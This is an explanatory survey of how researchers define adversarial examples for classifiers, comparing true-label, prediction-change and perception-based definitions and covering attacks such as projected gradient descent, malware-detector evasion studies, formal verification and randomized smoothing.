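# How to define an adversarial example: by the true label, by the model's own behaviour, by human perception or by the attacker

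## What adversarial examples are and where their definitions differ

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to get a wrong answer from a machine-learning model. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda with noise too faint for a person to see, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

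Nobody disputes that the altered panda picture is an adversarial example, because "gibbon" is wrong by any of three standards: the altered picture still shows a panda, the dataset labels the original as a panda, and the network itself classified the original as a panda. For some other inputs, these standards give different results, so whether the input counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition.

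### Classifiers, labels and distances

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour. Developers fit h to a training set of labelled inputs, then measure its accuracy on a test set of other labelled inputs from the same source. The true label of x is c(x), and the oracle is whatever supplies that label, for example a panel of people, a program run in a sandbox or a mathematical ground truth. A dataset records c(x) only for the inputs it contains, so it doesn't include true labels for the new inputs an attacker makes.

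The change that turns x into an altered input x' is a perturbation. To say that a perturbation is small, researchers need a distance, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add up, take the root. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Here is a four-pixel grey image, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two altered versions:

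| Image | Pixel values | ℓ0 from x | ℓ2 from x | ℓ∞ from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Version B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A limit of 0.1 on the ℓ∞ distance allows version A and rules out version B. A limit of one pixel under ℓ0 does the reverse. The inputs within the limit form a norm ball around x, and the limit is written ε or r.

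What counts as a small ε depends on the data. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, measured on GoogLeNet's pixel scale. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, they allowed 0.25, more than thirty times as much, because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and people can still read the digit.

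Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a change of under one percent per pixel can matter. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker moves every pixel by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε however many pixels there are. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 10,000 pixels, the sum moves by 10. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

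### How an attack searches

An attack is a search for a harmful perturbation inside the limit. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which is central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It needs a loss L(x, y), a number that rises as the model puts less probability on the label y. The attacker starts at x or at a random point in the norm ball and computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Every pixel then moves a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed range (this is the projection). The cycle repeats until the loss stops rising. Each round computes x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(gradient of L at x_now)), where Π is the projection.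 A single step of size ε gives the older fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they could not exclude a few isolated points with much higher loss. Throughout the search, y remains the label of the original x, and nobody relabels the altered image.

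In adversarial training, the developer perturbs inputs at each step to attack the current model and trains it to give them their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut one type of network's error on MNIST images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Where the term came from

People were making adversarial examples before the term existed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the practice to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter. The sender misspelled words typical of spam or added words typical of legitimate mail. The message had to stay readable, but the changes could be noticeable.

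In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that count how often certain keywords occur. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy, so they let the attacker only add keywords, up to a set number. Five to ten additions were enough to get a malicious file past the linear detector almost every time. Their attacker used all the additions allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, because the defender could catch a file that barely crossed the model's decision boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

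The same paper describes a toy experiment that alters a handwritten 3 to make a classifier label it a 7. The plain attack produced images that looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled them 7s. With an extra term that pulled the search towards typical 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and its true label is debatable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned by looking for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and they expected that change to be visible, such as a different background. Formally, they searched for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 size for which h(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were almost invisible.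 On the image network AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, and the network labelled the altered pictures shown in the paper "ostrich". Random noise was far less harmful. Digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while the adversarial digits never were. The paper also states that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", and this premise is what makes the errors alarming.

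The two lines of work began with different questions, and Biggio and Roli think the difference has caused confusion. In their view, the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A minimal change is suited to studying how sensitive a network is, but an attacker who can make a larger change will make one.

The wording changed over the next few years. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) still required the change to be small but made its purpose explicit, describing an input modified "very slightly in a way that is intended to cause" a misclassification. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, dropped the requirement that the change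 be small and defined an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) wrote that there was "no standard community-accepted definition" and that usage had evolved. He had coined the term while helping with the Szegedy paper, so he felt "somewhat within my rights to push a definition", and he promoted the one from the blog post. By that definition, his phone photo of an apple inside a mesh bag was an adversarial example, even though no one had perturbed anything, because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model.

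His preference did not displace the older usage. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as the result of a well-crafted, small perturbation of a natural input. Newer attacks on language models mostly go by other names. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists evasion among the attacks on predictive systems and prompt injection among those on generative ones.

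### The choices a definition has to make

These wordings differ in four respects, and a definition has to settle all four, explicitly or by default. The most consequential is the standard of comparison, which is what h(x') must differ from for x' to count as a success for the attacker.

Definitions also differ in how they limit x'. For images the limit is usually a norm ball, but the spammer's limit was a number of words and the PDF attacker's was a number of added keywords. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, adopts five settings from Gilmer and colleagues. From tightest to loosest, they allow the attacker to use: changes that people can't detect, changes that preserve the content of x, any input that avoids suspicion, any input that carries some required content, and any input at all.

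The last two settings raise the question of whether an adversarial example needs an original input x. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat examples built from a benign input as a special case called "grounded". But Carlini and Wagner do not count hidden voice commands (sounds that a speech recogniser takes for speech but people do not) because these resemble no original input, a criterion that would also exclude Goodfellow's apple.

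Definitions also differ on whether the attack must succeed. Goodfellow counts any input intended to cause an incorrect answer, while Fenaux and Kerschbaum count only inputs that do cause one.

### Three formulas

The choice of comparison is the easiest of the four to write down exactly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by it and found three formulas in use:

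| Definition | x' is adversarial if | The model's answer on x' differs from | What a tester has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-region | h(x') ≠ c(x') | the true label of the altered input | the true label of x' |
| Prediction-change | h(x') ≠ h(x) | the model's answer on the original | the model's two answers |
| Corrupted-instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original input | the true label of x |

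The error-region formula does not include the original input x, so it can also apply to an input not derived from another, such as the apple. The other two formulas need an original. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter hybrid from Suggala and colleagues, which requires the model's answer to differ from both c(x) and c(x').

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) observes that papers often leave their definition of an adversarial example implicit, and the works above support this. Mądry and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as inputs that the network classifies incorrectly, which reads like the error-region definition. But the loss they maximise contains the label of the original input, which matches the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues put the Szegedy paper under prediction change, although it refers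 to misclassification throughout.

Each formula gives a measure of a whole classifier, called the adversarial risk, which is the probability that the norm ball of size r around a randomly drawn input x contains at least one x' that satisfies the formula. At r = 0, where the attacker can change nothing, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the ordinary error rate, and the prediction-change risk is zero because the prediction stays the same. Carlini and Wagner, whose experiments take the original's true label as the standard, note that if a classifier is right on only 80% of inputs, the easiest attack on the other 20% is a change of size zero.

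Diochnos and colleagues point out that the formulas agree when the model is right about the original, h(x) = c(x), and the perturbation keeps the true label, c(x') = c(x). Then h(x), c(x) and c(x') are all the same label, so comparing h(x') with any of them gives the same result.

The definitions can disagree when either condition fails. Suppose a model reads a clean handwritten 3 as an 8, and still reads it as an 8 after a slight change that leaves it a 3. The changed image x' is adversarial under the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions, because 8 is the wrong label for both images, but not under the prediction-change definition, because the model's answer is the same. Now suppose the model reads the clean 3 correctly, and the attacker redraws the digit until people read it as a 7. If the model answers "7", x' is adversarial under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance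 definitions but not under the error-region definition. If the model still answers "3", x' is adversarial only under the error-region definition.

Anyone with a labelled test set can check the first condition, and experimenters can guarantee it by attacking only images that the model already classifies correctly, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The second condition concerns inputs that appear in no dataset. Hardly anyone would dispute it for a change of 0.007 per pixel to a photograph, but a change of 0.25 per pixel to a handwritten digit needs a justification, so Goodfellow and colleagues gave an argument about ink.

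## Definitions that compare the model with the true label

Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition, h(x') ≠ c(x'), by default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the model is wrong about the altered input. A changed prediction may have gone from wrong to right, and a prediction that differs from the original input's label may be correct for the altered input.

### Any input the model gets wrong

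The broadest form of the definition doesn't limit where x' comes from. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes it as covering any input that someone has created to make the classifier and the oracle disagree. The goal of robust classification is then for h to match the oracle on every input that has a true label, however rare or odd. These inputs far outnumber those in any dataset, partly because developers tend to clean up and standardise the data they collect.

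Some inputs, such as television static given to a digit classifier, have no true label. For these, Tramèr and colleagues let the oracle return ⊥, meaning "un-labelable". The classifier still outputs one of the ten digits, so the condition h(x') ≠ c(x'), read literally, would make every patch of static an adversarial example. To avoid this, they state the goal only for inputs to which the oracle assigns a class.

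Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image in the oracle's domain that the classifier gets wrong. They limit that domain to images that look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extends it to any input with a recognisable class, so a misclassified digit that is crude but legible counts under this definition but may not under Song and colleagues' definition.

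They argue for dropping closeness because attackers aren't limited to altering existing objects. Someone who can put stickers on a stop sign can also make a new sign, perhaps smaller or in a different font. Drivers would still recognise it, but it needn't be a close copy of any existing sign. If a car's classifier misreads it, the danger is the same as with the stickers.

### Distance as the oracle measures it

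Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, still require closeness but measure it differently. They observe that most earlier definitions required a changed prediction and a small perturbation but left out the oracle, which they define as a process that generates the true labels for a particular task. They assume that the oracle makes no random errors.

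Wang, Gao and Qi call the model f1 and the oracle f2, and split each into two steps. The first step, feature extraction, turns the raw input x into a description, g1(x) for the model and g2(x) for the oracle. The second step picks a label by applying a simple rule to that description, such as a weighted sum. A person reading a handwritten 0 extracts something like the shape of the stroke and ignores the background pixels. They cite neuroscience research in which the brain re-describes an image several times before deciding what it shows.

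Since there are two descriptions, there are two distances, d1 between the model's descriptions and d2 between the oracle's. A change to the background of a digit may be large in pixels and still leave d2 at zero. Given an original x, the altered input x' is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's answer changes: f1(x') ≠ f1(x).
2. The two inputs are close for the oracle: d2(g2(x), g2(x')) < δ2, where δ2 is a small limit.
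3. The true label stays the same: f2(x') = f2(x).

The third condition follows from the second if the oracle almost never gives different labels to inputs that it describes in nearly the same way. Wang, Gao and Qi say that most earlier studies relied on this assumption without stating it.

Their definition is a hybrid, because its first condition is the prediction-change formula. If the model is right about x, the three conditions imply that it is wrong about x', so x' also satisfies the error-region definition. But the conditions don't require the model to be right about x. If it classifies a clean 3 as an 8, and a slight change makes it classify the digit correctly, all three conditions hold and the corrected answer counts as a successful attack.

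Wang, Gao and Qi call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same answer to two inputs that the oracle labels alike and places within δ2 of each other. Their main result is a proof that, under a mild continuity assumption, this holds exactly when any two inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the model. They argue that a single unnecessary feature can therefore destroy robustness.

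A small example shows how. Suppose the oracle uses one feature, a, and the true label is "positive" whenever a is above zero. The model also extracts a second feature, b, and answers "positive" whenever a + b is above zero. In the available data b always equals a, so the model makes no mistakes on the test set. An attacker takes an input with a = 1 and b = 1 and changes b to −2. For the oracle the distance is zero, because a has not moved, and the true label is still "positive". The model's sum has dropped from 2 to −1, so its answer flips. (The extra feature does damage only if the decision step uses it. With a weight of zero on b, the sum would have stayed where it was.)

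Comparing the model's features with the oracle's gives four cases:

| The model's features | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| All of the oracle's, plus extra ones | No | Yes |
| Some of the oracle's, nothing extra | Yes | No |
| Some of the oracle's, plus extra ones | No | No |

Wang, Gao and Qi use the second row to explain why some networks score well on test sets but still fail under attack. They also use it to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another: the networks have probably learned some of the same unnecessary features. The extreme case of the third row is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is strong-robust because its answer never changes, but Wang, Gao and Qi call it useless. Under the error-region definition, every input from a class other than the one it always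 predicts would be an adversarial example for it.

For photographs, nobody can write down g2. Wang, Gao and Qi argue that many security tasks do have a usable oracle. They say people train classifiers for these tasks even when an oracle is available, because the classifiers are faster.

Another definition based on the true label keeps an ordinary norm and specifies which of the model's answers must be right. Take a task with two classes, panda (1) and wombat (−1), and let c return 0 for nonrelevant inputs, which show neither animal. Then x' is an adversarial example for x if it lies within δ of x, c(x)·c(x') > 0, h(x) = c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x'). The product is positive only if the two true labels are equal and neither is 0, so an attacker who adds noise until nobody can see the panda hasn't made an adversarial example. Requiring h(x) = c(x) also removes the oddity of the corrected 3. Song and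 colleagues define ordinary perturbation-based examples in essentially this way. Every input that meets these conditions is adversarial under all three formulas.

### Same behaviour, different classification

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, dropped the closeness requirement altogether in his keynote talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018). He began with the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift but which held an invading army. A malware detector makes the same kind of mistake when it labels a file "benign" and the file then attacks the victim's computer.

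His "oracle definition" starts from a seed x, an input whose behaviour the attacker wants to keep. An altered input x' is adversarial if the classifier gives it the class the attacker wants, such as "benign", and it keeps the behaviour that matters, written B(x') = B(x). It need not resemble x in any other way.

Evans contrasted this with what he called the "Biggio" definition, which replaces the condition on B with a limit on a simple distance such as ℓ2. He objected that every model with decision boundaries has adversarial examples under this definition, since inputs on either side of a boundary can be very close together. He also objected that the definition limits the attacker in a very unnatural way and treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable. By his count, six of the papers at the workshop where he spoke used the distance-based definition and three used the oracle definition.

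His example was an experiment on malicious PDF files in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), which tested two learned detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Both judge a file by its structure and similar properties without running it. Hidost's developers had designed it to resist evasion, and reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive of raised the number of malicious files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

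For the oracle, Xu and colleagues used Cuckoo, a sandbox that opens a file in a virtual machine with a PDF reader installed and records what happens. No program can recognise all malware, but they only had to check whether an altered file still did what the original did, which is easier. They compared the web addresses each version requested and the hosts it looked up, using a simulated network so that no malware could spread.

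They started with 10,980 malicious PDFs and ended with 500 seeds. The sandbox check eliminated most of the others. A static analysis had found code for network access in 9,688 files, but the sandbox detected network activity in only 1,414 of them. After they removed duplicates and files that their software corrupted, 1,384 remained, and both detectors caught 500 of these. An automated search then generated altered versions of each seed and used the sandbox to discard those that had lost the malicious behaviour.

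The search succeeded for all 500 seeds against both detectors. It found 16,985 files that evaded PDFrate and 2,859 that evaded Hidost. It ran on one desktop computer and took roughly a week or less for each detector. In one case the altered file was about fourteen times the size of the original, which shows that the method depends little on keeping the two files close. Xu and colleagues blame features that reflect accidental patterns in the training data and have no necessary connection with malicious behaviour. These are unnecessary features in Wang, Gao and Qi's sense.

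Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, give malware as an example where the true label is known, because disguising a file doesn't change what it is. In the PDF experiment, however, the label was known only after checking that the altered file still worked as malware. Many alterations broke it. When Xu and colleagues tried tools that look for malicious code without confirming that it runs, they got many apparent successes that would not have worked.

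The condition on B is stricter than a condition on labels. If an alteration replaced a file's original attack with a different one, the file would still be malicious, and a detector that classified it as benign would be wrong. The altered file would be an adversarial example under the error-region definition but not under Evans's, which requires the behaviour to stay the same.

### Correctness and perception

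Evans used human perception as the standard for images, just as program behaviour is the standard for malware. Goodfellow rejects this and defines adversarial examples by their deviation from "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Human labellers may be the best available approximation to that standard in object recognition, but people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. He argues that, ideally, a machine would be harder to fool than a person.

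If human perception defined the truth, a machine would be wrong by definition wherever it disagreed with people. Henderson and colleagues report a related argument from Elsayed and colleagues that if the definition refers to human perception, people cannot be susceptible to adversarial examples, yet experiments suggest that under some conditions they are. Henderson and colleagues' own example is "the dress", a photograph that became famous because viewers disagreed about the dress's colours, even though the fabric's actual colour does not depend on what viewers report.

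The argument is strongest when something other than opinion determines the correct label, as with the dress or a PDF file. It is weaker for a scribble that might be a 3, because which digit it is depends largely on how readers interpret it. The two views also differ less in practice than in principle, because anyone who tests an image classifier under Goodfellow's definition still ends up asking people what the images show.

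### What counts and what does not

If a change alters the true class and the model's answer changes to match, as with the 3 redrawn as a 7, definitions based on the true label don't count the result as an adversarial example. Henderson and colleagues found a case of this in machine translation. An attack meant to make an English-to-German system include "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") in its output did so by putting the words "dog" and "sit" into the English sentence. The attack achieved its goal, but the system had translated the altered sentence correctly.

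The pure error-region formula, h(x') ≠ c(x'), also covers changes of any size, ordinary errors, and the reverse of the usual attack, in which the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't. For example, of the 1,384 malicious PDFs left before the last filter, Hidost missed 882 in their original form. The formula counts each of these as an adversarial example, although Goodfellow's wording would exclude files that nobody had designed to fool a detector.

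Many researchers want to separate ordinary errors from those caused by perturbations. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala et al., 2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the classifier's prediction but not a reference classifier's label. Existing mistakes then count as standard error, and a tuning parameter sets the weight of the extra errors that perturbations cause. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025), a framework for evaluating image attacks with human participants, requires the model to classify the original image correctly, so that an attacker can't claim a success by leaving an already misclassified image unchanged.

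That is a good reason for the rule when the aim is to measure what an attack adds. The broader count is the relevant one for the overall risk of relying on a detector, because the 882 unaltered files it missed can harm users just as much as altered ones.

A perfect model has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because if h and c agree on every input, no x' can satisfy h(x') ≠ c(x'). By the measures Diochnos and colleagues use, such a model has zero adversarial risk at every limit r and infinite robustness, which they define as the average distance from a random input to the nearest misclassified one. Under the other two formulas, a perfect model can have a high adversarial risk, because they count its correct new answer as a failure whenever the attacker's change to the input also changes the true label.

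A perfect model, in this sense, agrees with the true label on every input, including those that the data source would never produce. A camera doesn't produce photographs with adversarial noise added, so a model could be right about every real photograph of a panda and still be wrong about the altered versions.

A very low error rate may not protect a classifier much either, even when the definition counts only genuine mistakes. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs that are strings of n bits, all equally likely. They prove that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, whatever the true labels are, an attacker can turn half of all strings into misclassified ones by flipping about 1.17√n bits in each. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. They note that the result does not cover the distributions that generate images or voices.

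### Defining the quantity and estimating it

The main objection to the error-region definition is that datasets don't contain the true label of x'. Wang, Webb and Rainforth call the definition "typically not measurable" for this reason and use the corrupted-instance formula instead. Tramèr and colleagues say that the broad definition was hard to work with because it depends on an oracle, and that researchers therefore turned to small perturbations of labelled inputs.

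Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a quantity and computing it are separate tasks. They accept that the other formulas might serve as approximations when nobody has the true label of x', but they see no reason for this to change the definition. Similarly, developers care about a model's ordinary error rate on all the inputs it might receive, and they estimate it from a few thousand labelled ones.

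Goodfellow treats the norm ball as a way to label attack images. Having people label every image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from a nearby image that already has one, and the ball marks how far they trust the copied label to stay correct. He calls it a common misconception that the ball is meant to keep perturbations imperceptible. In his view, researchers should make its radius, ε, as large as they can while preserving the class. Ideally they would test the model on all possible inputs, but they have no way to label them. He regards the resulting exercise as a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but does not model real security problems.

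Measuring error against copied labels is only partly like measuring test accuracy. The inputs in a test set have their own labels, and a larger random sample gives a better estimate. A perturbed input takes its label from the original input, and this copied label is wrong wherever the perturbation has changed the class. Adding more test images doesn't correct this. An attack makes the problem worse because it searches for inputs on which the model's output differs from the copied label, including inputs whose copied label is wrong.

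Researchers can also pay for new labels. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit from scratch to attack each of two networks, keeping only images that the network did not classify as the intended digit. Five paid workers labelled each image, or clicked "N/A" if it wasn't a proper digit, and the majority vote served as the true label. As a check, workers also labelled ordinary MNIST images, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images aimed at one network and 88.8% of those aimed at the other. For images intended as 1s, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%, so Song and colleagues would have wrongly counted about half of those images as successes if they had relied on the intended labels.

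That is roughly 50,000 judgements for each network, on a task that most adults can do at a glance. Fazlija and colleagues define c(x') as the label that people most often give to the altered image, and they also require that people not notice the modification. To test whether six attacks met the second requirement, they collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people, after screening participants for colour blindness. They recommend 18-minute sessions at a rate such as £9 an hour, which comes to £2.70 per person. In the PDF experiment, running files in the sandbox took up most of the search time, even though sixteen virtual machines working in parallel could test 1,000 files an hour.

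The labelling was manageable because all three projects needed labels only for inputs that an attack had already produced. One correctly labelled mistake proves that an adversarial example exists, but proving that there are none is much harder. Xu and colleagues say that a failed search with their own method would not be grounds for confidence in a detector, since another method might succeed. To rule out mistakes in a whole norm ball, a tester would have to know the true label of every input in it. Even a proof that the model gives the same answer throughout the ball rules out mistakes only if the true label is constant there too.

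## Definitions that need only the model's own behaviour

Under the prediction-change definition, x' is adversarial if it lies in the norm ball around x and h(x') ≠ h(x). A tester needs only the model, an input and a distance, so the test works on unlabelled inputs, even those for which nobody knows the correct answer. Anyone can check a reported example by running the model on both inputs and comparing the results.

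Under this definition, a computer can also sometimes prove that a ball contains no adversarial examples, because the model h is a fixed mathematical function and the proof only has to show that h gives the same answer for every input in the ball. When the inputs are photographs, nobody can prove that h classifies all of them correctly, because nobody has a formula for what a photograph shows.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

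Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes a classifier h assign a chosen label l to the altered image x + r. The search requires every pixel of x + r to stay between 0 and 1, but it doesn't use the true label of x.

This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the model's loss for the label l, and varied the weight to find a small r that still made the model output l.

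The size of the smallest r measures how far an input is from one the model would answer differently, which is separate from how accurate the model is. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested a linear MNIST classifier whose weights were forced to stay very small. It got 20% of test digits wrong, and reducing its accuracy to zero took an average change of 0.14 per pixel (root mean square). A network with two hidden layers got only 1.6% wrong, but a change of 0.058 was enough.

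The same paper describes a way to prove that no such change exists. Each layer of a network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on these factors from the weights alone. The product of the bounds limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the network's output. If that is too little to change which class scores highest, the model's answer stays the same. For AlexNet, the eight bounds they list run from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to nearly 800,000, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. They point out that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist.

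### Proving that the answer is constant

Researchers in formal verification call a model locally robust at x if h(x') = h(x) for every x' within ε of x. This holds exactly when x has no adversarial example under the prediction-change definition. A single MNIST image has more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, according to Mu and Lim (2025) in *Get Global Guarantees*. Verifiers can't check these one at a time, so they calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

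The simplest method is interval bound propagation. As an example, a made-up network takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). It outputs "3" if the margin 2u − 0.5v is above zero and "8" otherwise. For the image (0.6, 0.2), u is 0.4, v is 0.3 and the margin is 0.65, so the network outputs "3".

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. So u is at least 0.2 and v is at most 0.5, which makes the margin at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The margin is therefore always positive, and the network classifies every image in the ball as "3".

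With ε = 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.1 and the proof fails, although the true margin never drops below 0.05. This happens because the calculation combines the worst u with the worst v, and no single image produces both. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call such methods conservative because they may fail to certify an input even when no perturbation in the ball changes the answer. Exact methods determine whether such a perturbation exists, but they don't scale as well. A common way to tighten the limit is to split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately.

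Verification groups test their tools against each other every year. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a typical task as an MNIST classifier, one input image, a threshold ε and a time limit. Seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, with networks of between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. A tool earned 10 points for a correct result, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually didn't know the correct result beforehand. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply its counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it, so nobody had to judge what the image showed.

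Network size still limits these proofs. For one benchmark, the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, cut vision transformers (a common type of image network) down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The benchmark allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. For the other images, a proof would show only that the wrong answer stays the same under the allowed changes.

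### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f, without analysing the network. To classify x, g makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the answer that f gives most often on these copies. A small perturbation of x barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the frequencies of f's answers by much.

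Let pA be the probability of f's most frequent answer on the noisy copies, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Ninety percent of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

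The proof is short for two classes. Suppose f answers "panda" on 90% of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker wants to shift x until that share falls below half. Of all the classifiers with a 90% share at x, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Since 90% of the noise falls on the panda side, this boundary is 1.28σ from x, so the attacker has to move x by that distance, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5, before the share drops to half. Because this is the easiest case, the guarantee holds for any f with the same share, however large or complicated f is.

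Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the evidence is too weak, the procedure abstains. Even if f gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the certified radius is only about 4σ.

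All of this uses only f's answers. Researchers use the true label when they summarise the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images for which g's answer is certified out to a given radius and matches the dataset's label. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3, their best figure was 12%. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

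### Stable but wrong

A certificate proves that the model gives the same answer for every input within some radius of an input x. Researchers often describe this radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that it is only the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. If the model is wrong about x, it may be right about that nearest input.

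The difference matters most once a system is in use. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that it lies well past the decision boundary and the model classifies it as a gibbon. The defender, who sees only the altered picture, can still obtain a certificate that the model classifies every picture within the radius as a gibbon. Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show that an input is safe. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual description is accurate in many academic experiments, where the researchers know the true class of x.

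They also agree that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make it complete, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection. This criticism is about how people present certificates and doesn't affect the theorems. If a defender knows that the model is right about x and that the true label is constant in the ball, the certificate does guarantee that the model is right throughout the ball.

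### Asking for the true label once

The corrupted-instance definition, h(x') ≠ c(x), falls between prediction change, which needs no true label, and definitions that need the true label of x'. It takes the true label of the original input x and applies it to every point in the ball around x. Diochnos and colleagues see one advantage over prediction change, which is that the tester no longer has to assume the model was right about x. The tester still has to assume that the true label is the same throughout the ball, and if it is, every x' that satisfies the formula is a mistake by the model.

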